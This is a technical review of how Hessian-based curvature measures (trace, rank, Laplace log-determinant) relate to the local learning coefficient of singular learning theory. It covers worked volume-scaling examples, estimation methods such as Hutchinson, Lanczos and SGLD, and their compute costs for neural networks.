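# Hessian-based complexity measures and the local learning coefficient: when curvature can replace sampling

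## What the learning coefficient measures and what the Hessian measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC, symbol λ) measures how complex a statistical model is at a particular setting of its parameters. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed for models with redundant parameters, such as neural networks. The lower λ is, the more nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the same region through its curvature. Researchers condense it into single numbers such as its trace (the sum of the curvatures), its rank (the number of non-zero curvatures) or an estimate of the model evidence by the Laplace approximation, which treats the region as a Gaussian. In the models of classical statistics, the Hessian's rank determines λ. In neural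 networks it often does not, so a curvature measure may be a poor substitute for λ.

### Why a cheaper number would be useful

People want a substitute for sampling because of how they use the LLC. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, proposed estimating λ by random sampling in networks far too large for exact calculation. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, then used this method at checkpoints throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters and of a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained on synthetic regression problems. They marked the boundary of a developmental stage wherever the LLC curve flattened out.

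The plateaus divided the language model's training into five stages, most of which matched changes that the researchers could confirm by other means. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, then learned common longer sequences, and then formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

The LLC also helps to compare networks that have the same training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this use alongside tracking development. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, under different settings, the training loss reached zero in most runs, but the LLC estimates still differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on test images.

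Each checkpoint on such a curve requires a separate sampling run, and the sampler also needs tuning. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) used 2,500 sampling steps per estimate for networks with only three inputs, and discarded the first 750. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the usual estimators need many passes through the data to stabilize.

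### The loss, the Hessian and the Fisher information

A model with d parameters, collected in a vector w, assigns to each input x a probability distribution p(y|x,w) over outputs y. The training loss on n samples is the average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w),

which for a classifier or a language model is the familiar cross-entropy. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole data distribution. This distinction is easy to lose and worth keeping: λ is a property of L, while everything that anyone computes in practice comes from L_n.

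The Hessian H at a parameter w is the d × d matrix with entries ∂²L/∂w_i∂w_j. It has d perpendicular principal directions, and its eigenvalue h_i is the curvature of the loss along the i-th of them. At a minimum w* the slope is zero and no curvature is negative, so that for a small displacement v

L(w* + v) = L(w*) + ½ Σ h_i v_i² + terms of third and higher order,

where v_i is the part of v along direction i. The rank r is the number of non-zero h_i. A direction with h_i = 0 is degenerate. The quadratic term is missing there, and that is all the Hessian reveals about it: the loss may stay constant along the direction, or it may rise at fourth order or higher.

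The Fisher information matrix is closely related to the Hessian. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the model at w, of the outer product of the gradient of log p with itself, and it measures how quickly the model's distribution changes as the parameters move. Muta and Imaizumi state that the two matrices agree when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model at w reproduces the true distribution exactly. This is because the second derivative of −log p equals the outer product of the gradients minus the second derivative of p, divided by p. If the data come from p, this last term averages to the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always one. Halfway through training, or on real data that no setting of the network fits perfectly, the term remains, so a number computed from the Fisher matrix only approximates the same number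 computed from the Hessian.

Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite (hence invertible) everywhere, and singular otherwise. Linear regression with independent inputs is regular. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is singular because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians behind the LLC estimator, considers this kind of redundancy rather dull because it is present almost everywhere. In his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he says the theory is interesting because of the redundancies that differ from one solution to another.

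### Volume scaling

Take a minimum w* and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss and no other minimum is more degenerate. Let V(ε) be the volume of all points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most ε. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c depends on the details of the basin. The multiplicity m is a positive integer that equals 1 in most simple cases, where the logarithmic factor drops out and V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) define λ as the slope of log V against log ε in the limit ε → 0, which is perhaps the easiest way to picture it.

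With one parameter w, the condition w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the loss w² has λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A constant loss excludes no values of w at any tolerance, so the volume does not shrink and λ = 0. The second derivatives of these losses at the origin are 2, 0 and 0 respectively. The Hessian therefore cannot distinguish the quartic loss, which depends on w, from the constant loss, which does not.

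Two parameters leave room for more. The region w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2. Steepening one direction to 100w₁² + w₂² squeezes the disc into an ellipse of area πε/10. The constant c has dropped by a factor of ten and λ is still 1. In general a positive curvature contributes one half to the exponent however large or small it is, and a regular model therefore has λ = d/2 at its minimum. (*Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) derives this value from a lemma on positive-definite quadratic forms.)

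The loss w₁²w₂⁴ behaves differently. Its second derivatives are all zero at the origin, and its learning coefficient is λ = 1/4. On the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the condition w₁²w₂⁴ ≤ ε means |w₁| ≤ ε^(1/2)/w₂². This allows every value of w₁ when |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), and beyond that the allowed range of w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows. The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, and its exponent is λ.

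| Loss near the minimum | V(ε) | Curvatures at the origin | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| constant, for w between −1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴, on the square | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

This last function is the loss of a very small neural network. The network has one hidden unit that squares its input, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so it computes b(ax)² = ba²x². If the target is always zero, the squared error is proportional to b²a⁴. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies this family of networks and finds that the squaring unit has λ = 1/4 when the target is zero and λ = 1/2 for any non-zero target that the network can represent. The architecture and the number of parameters are the same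 in both cases.

These values follow a general rule. When the excess loss is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) · w₂^(2k₂) · …, λ is the smallest of the values 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of factors that attain it. For w₁²w₂⁴, the values are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. For w₁²w₂², both are 1/2, so m = 2 and the volume has a logarithmic factor. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, guarantees that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss into this product form, though the rule then needs a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume. Finding these coordinates for a real network is difficult, and exact values of λ are known for only a few families of models.

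Because λ is defined in the limit ε → 0, a measurement at finite tolerance can differ from it. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small constant c. The curvature at the minimum is 2c², which is positive, so λ = 1/2. But the quadratic term outweighs the quartic one only where |w| is below c, which corresponds to tolerances below roughly c⁴. (The paper prints the crossover as the fourth root of c, but setting the two terms equal gives the fourth power.) With c = 0.1, measuring the slope of the volume at tolerances well above 0.0001 gives a value close to 1/4, even though the Hessian and λ agree on 1/2.

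### Free energy and the sampling estimator

Bayesian statistics gives the exponent its meaning as a complexity. The evidence for a region of parameter space is the integral of likelihood times prior over that region, and the free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the evidence. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. Watanabe's theorem, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, states that for a neighbourhood of w*

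F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The first term measures how well the model fits the n samples, and the second is a penalty for complexity. In a regular model λ = d/2, so the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, and the Laplace approximation gives the same penalty. In a singular model λ can be much smaller than d/2.

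Suppose region A has a loss lower by 0.001 per sample than region B, and an LLC higher by 2. With 10,000 samples, the fit term favors A by 10 and the complexity term favors B by about 18, so the posterior puts more mass on B. With 100,000 samples, the terms are 100 and 23, so it puts more mass on A. The posterior jumps from the simpler solution to the more accurate one somewhere between these sample sizes. Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in training with this kind of jump in mind, but they present the step from Bayesian updating to gradient descent as an analogy, and no theorem covers it.

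The volume law explains both the log n term and the method for estimating λ. Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss and Z(t) for the integral of exp(−tK) over the neighbourhood. Points whose excess loss is near ε contribute about exp(−tε) each, so Z(t) is approximately t times the integral of exp(−tε)V(ε) over ε. Substituting V(ε) = cε^λ gives a constant times t^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is λ log t plus a constant, which for t = n is the complexity term of the free energy. Its derivative with respect to t is λ/t, which is also the average of K under a density proportional to exp(−tK). Multiplying the average excess loss by t therefore gives λ. The average is 1/(2t) for w², 1/(4t) for w⁴ and zero for a constant loss, which gives the three values in the table.

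The LLC estimate is this same calculation carried out on real data:

LLC estimate = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n.

Here n is the number of samples and L_n(w*) is the training loss at the parameter under study. E[L_n(w)] is the average training loss over parameters w drawn from a density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The inverse temperature β flattens the posterior so that the sampler also visits slightly worse parameters. Its value, 1/log n, comes from Watanabe's work on estimating the free energy from a single temperature. The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the density penalises distance from w*. With a million samples, β is about 0.07 and nβ is about 72,000. An LLC of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.0014, so the method has to resolve very small differences in loss.

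The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeatedly takes small steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and fresh Gaussian noise. The researcher discards the early steps, treats the remaining parameters as approximate draws from the density above, and averages their losses to estimate E[L_n(w)].

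The result is an estimate at a finite sample size and a finite scale. It depends on β and γ as well as on the loss, so it can differ from λ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, the localised average recovers λ exactly in the limit of infinite data. The evidence for this is good where the true value is known. The test cases in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) include deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and have known learning coefficients, and the estimates matched the theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No true values are available for ResNets and transformers, so comparisons between related models are safer than absolute readings. Using the estimator on checkpoints stretches the theory further, because λ is strictly defined only at a local minimum and a network in mid-training is seldom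 at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the estimates remained stable throughout training as long as γ was strong enough.

### Minima where half the rank is exact

There is one important class of singular models in which the curvatures are sufficient after all. Lau and colleagues call a minimum minimally singular when it lies on a smooth surface of minima and the loss has positive curvature in every direction away from that surface. Mathematicians know the condition as Morse–Bott. The Morse–Bott lemma then supplies local coordinates (x, y) in which x runs along the surface and the loss is

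L = L(w*) + y₁² + y₂² + … + y_r².

The condition that the excess loss is at most ε puts no restriction on x and confines y to an r-dimensional ball of radius ε^(1/2). The volume of this ball is proportional to ε^(r/2), and therefore

λ = r/2 exactly, with m = 1.

Murfet gave Filan an example with ten parameters and a loss that is a sum of eight squares. The minima form a two-dimensional plane, and λ is 8/2 = 4. A regular minimum is the special case in which the set of minima is a single point and the number of squares, r, equals the number of parameters, d.

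Graziani proves a version of the result for networks with polynomial activations and Gaussian noise. Suppose the map from parameters to functions has its maximal rank k at every parameter that produces the target function. Under this condition, the map is a projection onto k of the parameters in suitable coordinates, and an integral in polar coordinates gives λ = k/2 with multiplicity one. For example, the minima of the squaring unit with a non-zero target form smooth curves on which ba² equals the target coefficient. The Hessian has rank one there, and λ is 1/2.

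The same unit with a zero target shows how the condition can fail. The minima of w₁²w₂⁴ are the two coordinate axes. At a point on the axis w₁ = 0, away from the origin, the loss is w₁² times a positive factor, so the minimum is minimally singular and r/2 = λ = 1/2. Away from the origin on the other axis, the minima also form a smooth line, but the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from it, so the rank is zero and λ is 1/4. At the origin the axes cross, so the minima do not form the smooth surface that the definition requires. Bushnaq and colleagues name these two obstacles, quartic directions and sets of minima that intersect themselves, as the reasons half the rank and λ differ in general.

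The Hessian at a single point also can't show whether a minimum is minimally singular. That requires the loss to be constant along the d − r degenerate directions, or along curves tangent to them, but a zero eigenvalue is equally compatible with a quartic rise.

The learning coefficient λ and the Hessian also react differently to a change of coordinates. A smooth, invertible change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which alters c but not λ. It also preserves the Hessian's rank at a minimum, but the curvatures can change. Measuring a parameter in units ten times as large, for example, multiplies the second derivative with respect to it by 100. The trace, the rank and the Laplace evidence therefore relate to λ in different ways, although they all come from the same matrix, and we have to check separately which properties of the LLC each one keeps.

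## Computing the trace, the rank and the log-determinant, and what each costs

The Hessian of the three-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied has nine trillion entries, which would fill about 36 terabytes in 32-bit precision. Researchers don't write out a matrix this large. Instead, they estimate its trace, its rank and its log-determinant (the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, which the Laplace approximation needs) by multiplying the matrix with well-chosen vectors. This works very well for the trace but much less well for the rank and the log-determinant, because both depend on the small curvatures, which are the hardest to resolve.

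### Multiplying a vector by the Hessian

A Hessian-vector product takes a vector v with one entry per parameter and returns Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. The software computes the gradient g(w), then the number g(w)·v with v held fixed, and then differentiates that number with respect to w. The result is exact up to rounding, and the software never stores a d × d matrix.

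In a linear layer, an ordinary gradient takes three matrix multiplications, one on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) counts nine for a Hessian-vector product, three times as many. *Commutator Memory* (2026), which uses exact products in language models of up to eight billion parameters, counts two forward-backward passes for each product and counts the initial gradient separately. Measured times are similar. In *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026), an optimiser that adds one Hessian-vector product to every step took 2.7 times as much GPU time per epoch as the version without it. The second differentiation also needs more memory, because the software has to keep the record of how it computed the gradient.

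Finite differences avoid the extra memory. They approximate the Hessian-vector product by subtracting the gradient at w − εv from the gradient at w + εv and dividing by 2ε, so each product takes two gradient computations. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, chose this method because it works when the parameters are split across many GPUs. For a v of length one, they put the typical error at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. Errors of this size have little effect on large curvatures but can be larger than the small ones. The result also depends on ε. In a model with 160 million parameters, the large curvatures stood out clearly for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

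### The trace from random signs

Hutchinson's estimator needs only these products. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, compute Hv, and take the inner product with v:

vᵀHv = Σ_i H_ii v_i² + Σ_{i≠j} H_ij v_i v_j.

Every v_i² equals 1, so the first sum is the trace. Each product v_i v_j in the second sum is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so that sum averages to zero. The mean of vᵀHv over many random vectors, called probes, therefore approaches the trace.

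Suppose H is the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and the entries of the probe v are random signs, ±1. Then vᵀHv is 6 when the signs are equal and 2 when they are opposite, which averages to the trace, 4. The variance of a single draw is 2Σ_{i≠j} H_ij², which is also 4 here, and averaging m probes divides it by m. Only the off-diagonal entries contribute to the variance, so one probe gives the exact trace of a diagonal matrix.

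The variance of a one-probe trace estimate is at most twice the sum of the squared curvatures. If no curvature is negative, the standard error with m probes is therefore at most √(2/m) times the trace, or 14% for 100 probes. The error is close to this bound when one curvature dominates. With 100 equal curvatures and the rest zero, the error is at most 1.4% for the same number of probes. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network does not by itself need more probes. In mid-training, however, negative curvatures can cancel much of the positive part of the trace, and the error may then be large compared with what remains.

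The trace is also easier to estimate from batches of data, because it is linear in the matrix and the Hessian of an average loss is the average of the Hessians of the individual losses. Each probe can therefore use a fresh batch, and the mean still approaches the full-data trace. The rank and the log-determinant are not linear, so averaging them over small batches gives a biased estimate.

### Lanczos steps and the spectral density

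The Lanczos method finds the largest and smallest curvatures. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length one and computes Hq₁. It records the component of Hq₁ along q₁ as α₁ and subtracts that component. The length of the remainder is β₁, and rescaling the remainder to length one gives q₂. Each later step multiplies the newest vector by H, removes the components along that vector and the one before it, and rescales as before. The method uses one Hessian-vector product per step. After k steps, the α's on the diagonal and the β's on either side of it form a small k × k matrix T.

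The eigenvalues of T are called Ritz values. The largest and smallest converge quickly to the extreme curvatures of H, because repeated multiplication by H amplifies the directions with the strongest curvature. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) used 50 steps to estimate the largest Hessian eigenvalue of small transformers.

In exact arithmetic, removing the last two directions from each new vector keeps it perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors break this orthogonality, and T then acquires "ghosts", which are copies of eigenvalues already found. Storing every q and subtracting the new vector's components along all of them at each step fixes this. A hundred stored vectors take 1.2 gigabytes for a network with three million parameters, which is manageable, but even ten take 2.8 terabytes for a network with 70 billion.

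Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns the same calculation into an estimate of the whole spectrum. Each Ritz value θ_j has a weight τ_j², the square of the first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T. The weights add up to one, and each approximates the share of the starting vector's squared length that lies in directions with curvature near θ_j. A random starting vector spreads its length evenly over all d directions on average, so d times the weight estimates how many curvatures lie there. For any function f, summing over the Ritz values and averaging over probes gives

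Σ_i f(h_i) ≈ d × average over probes of Σ_j τ_j² f(θ_j).

The sum estimates the trace when f(h) = h, and a single Lanczos step is enough for this. When f is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the sum estimates the number of curvatures above the threshold, which is the usual numerical substitute for the rank. When f(h) = log h, the sum estimates the log-determinant. A researcher who has run the Lanczos steps can therefore estimate all three without running more.

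The estimates are not equally reliable. After k steps, the rule is exact for its starting vector when f is a polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1. Polynomials approximate the threshold function and the logarithm badly, because the threshold function jumps and the logarithm falls steeply near zero. The effective number of parameters, the sum of h_i/(h_i + c), replaces the jump with a smooth rise and is easier to estimate as long as c is not tiny.

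In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) estimated the fraction of zero curvatures in a 16-million-parameter image classifier from the weight of the Ritz value nearest zero. The estimate was mostly at or above the theoretical minimum of about 96%, but fell below it when a second Ritz value landed nearby and took some of the weight. He notes that changing the number of Lanczos steps can change the result.

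### Spectra of billion-parameter models

The problem is far more severe in large language models. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter model with ten Lanczos steps and no stored vectors. On Wikipedia text, nine of the ten Ritz values were large, positive or negative, but together they represented only about 50 directions. The tenth, at 0.0145, represented the remaining 70 billion. On news text, the corresponding value was 0.0000011. With a threshold of 0.001, the estimated rank is therefore almost full on Wikipedia text and nearly zero on news text. The contribution of these remaining directions to the log-determinant changes from −4.2 per parameter to −13.7.

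The two runs used different data, but Granziol attributes the different results to the method, because the estimated spectrum only has to match the moments of the true one. He thinks another random start on the first dataset would probably have put the lump near zero as well. He concludes that he cannot tell from his spectra whether the Hessian is really low-rank or just has very many nearly flat directions. The spectrum also contained Ritz values as low as −82,000, for which the logarithm is undefined.

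He ran this on eight H200 GPUs and reports 24 GPU-hours per Hessian-vector-product run and 1,440 GPU-hours for the whole project, including smaller experiments and failed starts. Granziol and Juarev later computed a Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter model in 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer, even though their batch was two and a half times as large. Lanczos added less than 2% to the time spent on the products. They also published a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, using ten Lanczos steps on sequences of 64 tokens. At two gradients per product, a ten-step probe takes only about as much compute as 20 gradient passes over the same text, but it gives just ten points of a spectrum with 120 billion curvatures.

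Running Lanczos for more steps does help. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that runs of 10 to 20 steps poorly resolve the tail of the spectrum, where the small curvatures lie. They instead ran very long Lanczos sequences on a model with about 150 million parameters and could follow its curvatures over six orders of magnitude. Below a group of large curvatures, whose number depended on the vocabulary size, they found a smooth power-law decline. A spectrum of this shape has no gap at which to stop counting, so the approximate rank depends on the chosen threshold even when the spectrum is accurate.

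### Replacing the matrix with something simpler

Many programs that report "Hessian" quantities use a simpler matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first takes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and carries it back to the parameters through the outputs' first derivatives. The second contains the outputs' second derivatives, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part. Meterez and colleagues use it because it has no negative curvatures. For cross-entropy with softmax outputs, it equals the Fisher matrix.

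A two-parameter network with output ab, target 1 and loss ½(ab − 1)² shows what the Gauss–Newton matrix can miss. Wherever ab = 1, the error is zero and the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the true Hessian. At a = b = 0, the true Hessian has curvatures 1 and −1, so the point is a saddle, but the Gauss–Newton matrix is zero and makes it look flat. Substituting the Gauss–Newton matrix for the Hessian is therefore safe at a perfect fit but risky at a mid-training checkpoint.

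The empirical Fisher matrix takes even less compute, because it needs no second differentiation. It averages the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, using the training labels, whereas the true Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model. Its trace is the average squared length of the per-example gradients. But these gradients shrink as the fit improves. For a squared-error loss with unit noise, an example with error e contributes e² times what it contributes to the Gauss–Newton matrix. If every error is 0.1, the empirical Fisher matrix is a hundred times smaller than the Gauss–Newton matrix, and at a perfect fit it is zero, however steep the surrounding loss. If its trace falls during training, that may only reflect the falling training loss.

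A diagonal approximation keeps only the Hessian's d diagonal entries and discards all interaction between parameters. This preserves the trace but can change the rank and log-determinant. In the two-parameter network at a = b = 1, every entry of the Hessian is 1. Its curvatures are 2 and 0, because decreasing b can offset an increase in a and leave the output unchanged. The true rank is therefore 1 and the true log-determinant is minus infinity, but the diagonal approximation gives a rank of 2 and a log-determinant of 0. It misses the kind of redundancy that lowers λ, here from 1 to 1/2.

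Block-diagonal approximations of the Hessian keep the interactions within each layer and discard those between layers. Granziol and Juarev multiplied a random vector by the full Hessian of a 600-million-parameter language model and by its block-diagonal version, with one block for each of 28 layers. The relative error was 0.94, and in a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model it was 1.21. Some of this error comes from using a random vector, since most of its length lies outside any given block and many small interactions can add up. The block-diagonal version still gives the exact trace, but it should be checked before it is used for the rank or the log-determinant.

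Kronecker-factored approximations compress each layer's block further by replacing it with two small matrices, one for the correlations among the layer's inputs and one for the correlations among the gradients at its outputs, and treating the two as independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, while each factor has a million. Multiplying the factors' eigenvalues together in pairs gives the eigenvalues of the approximated block. This makes the rank and the log-determinant easy to compute, but finding the factors' eigenvalues takes time that grows with the cube of the layer's width. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) built an approximation of this family for a one-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU, including only 219 seconds for gradients. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out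 in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the error from forcing the matrix into this factored form remains even with an infinite sample.

### The bill, in gradient evaluations

This comparison assumes that all methods use the same batch size and that a Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two to three gradients. An LLC estimate with four chains of 3,000 steps takes 12,000 gradients. Computing the losses it needs takes no extra work if the researcher reuses the sampling batches, as Hoogland and colleagues did.

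| Estimate | Hessian-vector products | Gradient evaluations | Saving against the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, 100 probes | 100 | 200–300 | 40–60 times |
| Spectral density, 10 probes of 100 steps | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 4–6 times |
| LLC, 4 chains of 3,000 steps | none | 12,000 | – |

Assuming equal batches is fair for the trace, which can use fresh data for every probe, but it can understate the computation needed for the spectral density. Lanczos has to multiply by the same matrix at every step, so the data must stay fixed, and a small batch may give a poor picture of the full Hessian. For example, in a classifier with ten classes, the Gauss–Newton matrix of 1,000 examples has rank at most 10,000, even if the network has millions of parameters. With a batch ten times as large as the sampler's, the spectral density takes as much computation as 20,000 to 30,000 of the sampler's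 gradients, which is more than sampling takes. Large batches are not always necessary. Granziol and Juarev found that thirty times more data hardly changed the spectrum of their 160-million-parameter model. But their evidence concerns the spectrum's overall shape, and the rank and the log-determinant depend on fine detail near zero.

The saving also depends on how thoroughly one samples. For their regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues ran ten chains of 5,000 steps with batches of 1,024, or 50,000 gradients per checkpoint. A 100-probe trace on batches of that size would reduce the compute by a factor of roughly 170 to 250. For the two-layer language model they ran 20 chains of only 200 steps, so the trace would reduce the compute by a factor of 13 to 20, and the spectral density by a factor of less than 2. Sampling for the language model took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU over all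 checkpoints. For repeat runs with other random seeds they used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about two TPU-hours per training run. These figures exclude the trial runs for setting the sampler's step size, β and γ.

Hoogland and colleagues describe the LLC as the more scalable measure because, in their experience, the compute needed to estimate it grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters, while the full Hessian grows quadratically. This is correct for the full matrix, which takes d products to fill and d² numbers to store, but not for the methods above, where the compute per product is also linear in d. Their own comparison used PyHessian, a library built on Hessian-vector products, to compute a trace and the largest eigenvalues. The sampler also scales well with the size of the dataset. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*,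 compared it with an older method that computes the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. On small ReLU networks with 100 to 100,000 samples, the two gave nearly the same estimates, and the sampler's speed advantage grew with the dataset. Hessian-vector products computed on batches have the same advantage.

Few studies directly time a curvature method against a sampler. Kreer and colleagues compared a refined Kronecker-factored method with Langevin sampling on a different problem, finding which training examples influence a prediction. The curvature method was about five times faster on an image classifier with two million parameters, but about a hundred times slower on the largest language models they tried. Part of that reversal comes from the task, because they wanted a score for every pair of tokens, which suits the sampler. But in any use of the curvature method, compute time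 would still grow with the cube of layer width.

Among the curvature proxies, only the trace and the largest eigenvalue reliably take less compute than an LLC estimate, usually by a factor of ten to a few hundred. A rough spectral density may take about a fifth as much compute as the LLC estimate. An accurate log-determinant may save nothing, because the number of Lanczos steps it needs can grow as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. For the six orders of magnitude that Meterez and colleagues resolved, this suggests about 1,000 steps per probe. Ten probes would then take as much compute as 20,000 to 30,000 gradients, about twice as much as the LLC estimate in the table. Counting the curvatures above a threshold can take just as much compute when many curvatures lie close to the threshold.

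## Hessian trace: average sharpness, not a count of constrained directions

The trace takes the least compute of the curvature measures. It gives the average rise in loss when random noise shifts every parameter a little, so it measures how sharp a minimum is. Making the loss steeper raises the trace but doesn't change λ.

### The average rise in loss under random noise

Add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every parameter at a minimum w*. The displacement v_i along each principal direction then has mean square σ², so the quadratic term ½h_i v_i² contributes ½h_iσ² on average. Summing over the directions gives

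E[L(w* + v)] − L(w*) ≈ ½σ² Σ h_i = ½σ² Tr(H).

With a trace of 1,000 and σ = 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.05. The formula also works at a checkpoint that is not a minimum, because the noise is equally likely to go up or down a slope, so the slope term averages to zero. Any negative curvatures there subtract from the total.

The same expression appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the gap between training and test error for networks with randomly perturbed weights. Such a bound combines the average training loss under the perturbation with a term that grows with the distance between the perturbed weights' distribution and a reference distribution that does not depend on the training data. Lau and colleagues describe the rise in loss under the perturbation as the canonical PAC-Bayes flatness measure. With Gaussian noise, this rise is approximately ½σ²Tr(H).

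The LLC estimate is also an average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ, but it uses different noise. The sampler moves far from w* along flat directions and stays close to it along steep ones. Without the localisation penalty, a direction with curvature h has variance 1/(nβh), so h cancels from its average rise in loss and the estimate counts directions, with one half for each. A very strong localisation penalty prevents this and makes the LLC estimate proportional to the trace. Lau and colleagues add that the posterior around a minimum of a singular model is not Gaussian, which makes the Gaussian in the PAC-Bayes measure a doubtful choice.

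### Rescaling the weights changes the trace

In the earlier two-parameter network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At the point (a, 1/a), the Hessian has diagonal entries 1/a² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its determinant is zero, so it has rank 1 and its trace, a² + 1/a², equals its only non-zero eigenvalue. The trace is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10. The network computes the same function at both points, and both minima are minimally singular with rank 1, so λ is 1/2 at both.

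The trace grows because the first weight multiplies every change in the second. At a = 10, increasing the second weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.005. At a = 1, the same step raises the loss by 0.00005.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this effect against the idea that flat minima generalise better. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second grow by the same factor. If the two layers originally contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace, the new trace is

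T₁/α² + α²T₂.

When both contributions are positive, some choice of α makes the trace as large as we like, but no choice makes it smaller than 2√(T₁T₂). In a deeper network, rescaling can raise many curvatures at once. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, rescaling can push at least r − k curvatures above any chosen value.

Normalisation also allows changes in the other direction. Weight normalisation divides a weight vector by its own length and multiplies it by a separate scale parameter, so doubling the vector leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvatures with respect to it by four. Rescaling the vector at any minimum can therefore make the curvatures in these weights as small or as large as one likes.

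### Why λ survives a change of parameters

Suppose a smooth map φ with a smooth inverse turns the old parameters u into new ones, and the loss is the same at corresponding points. The volume of low-loss points in the new parameters is

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dφ(u)| du, over the points u near u* with L(u) − L(u*) < ε.

Here Dφ is the matrix of first derivatives of φ, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which φ stretches small volumes near u. This factor is never zero, because φ has a smooth inverse. On a small closed ball around the minimum u*, it therefore stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, which gives

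c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

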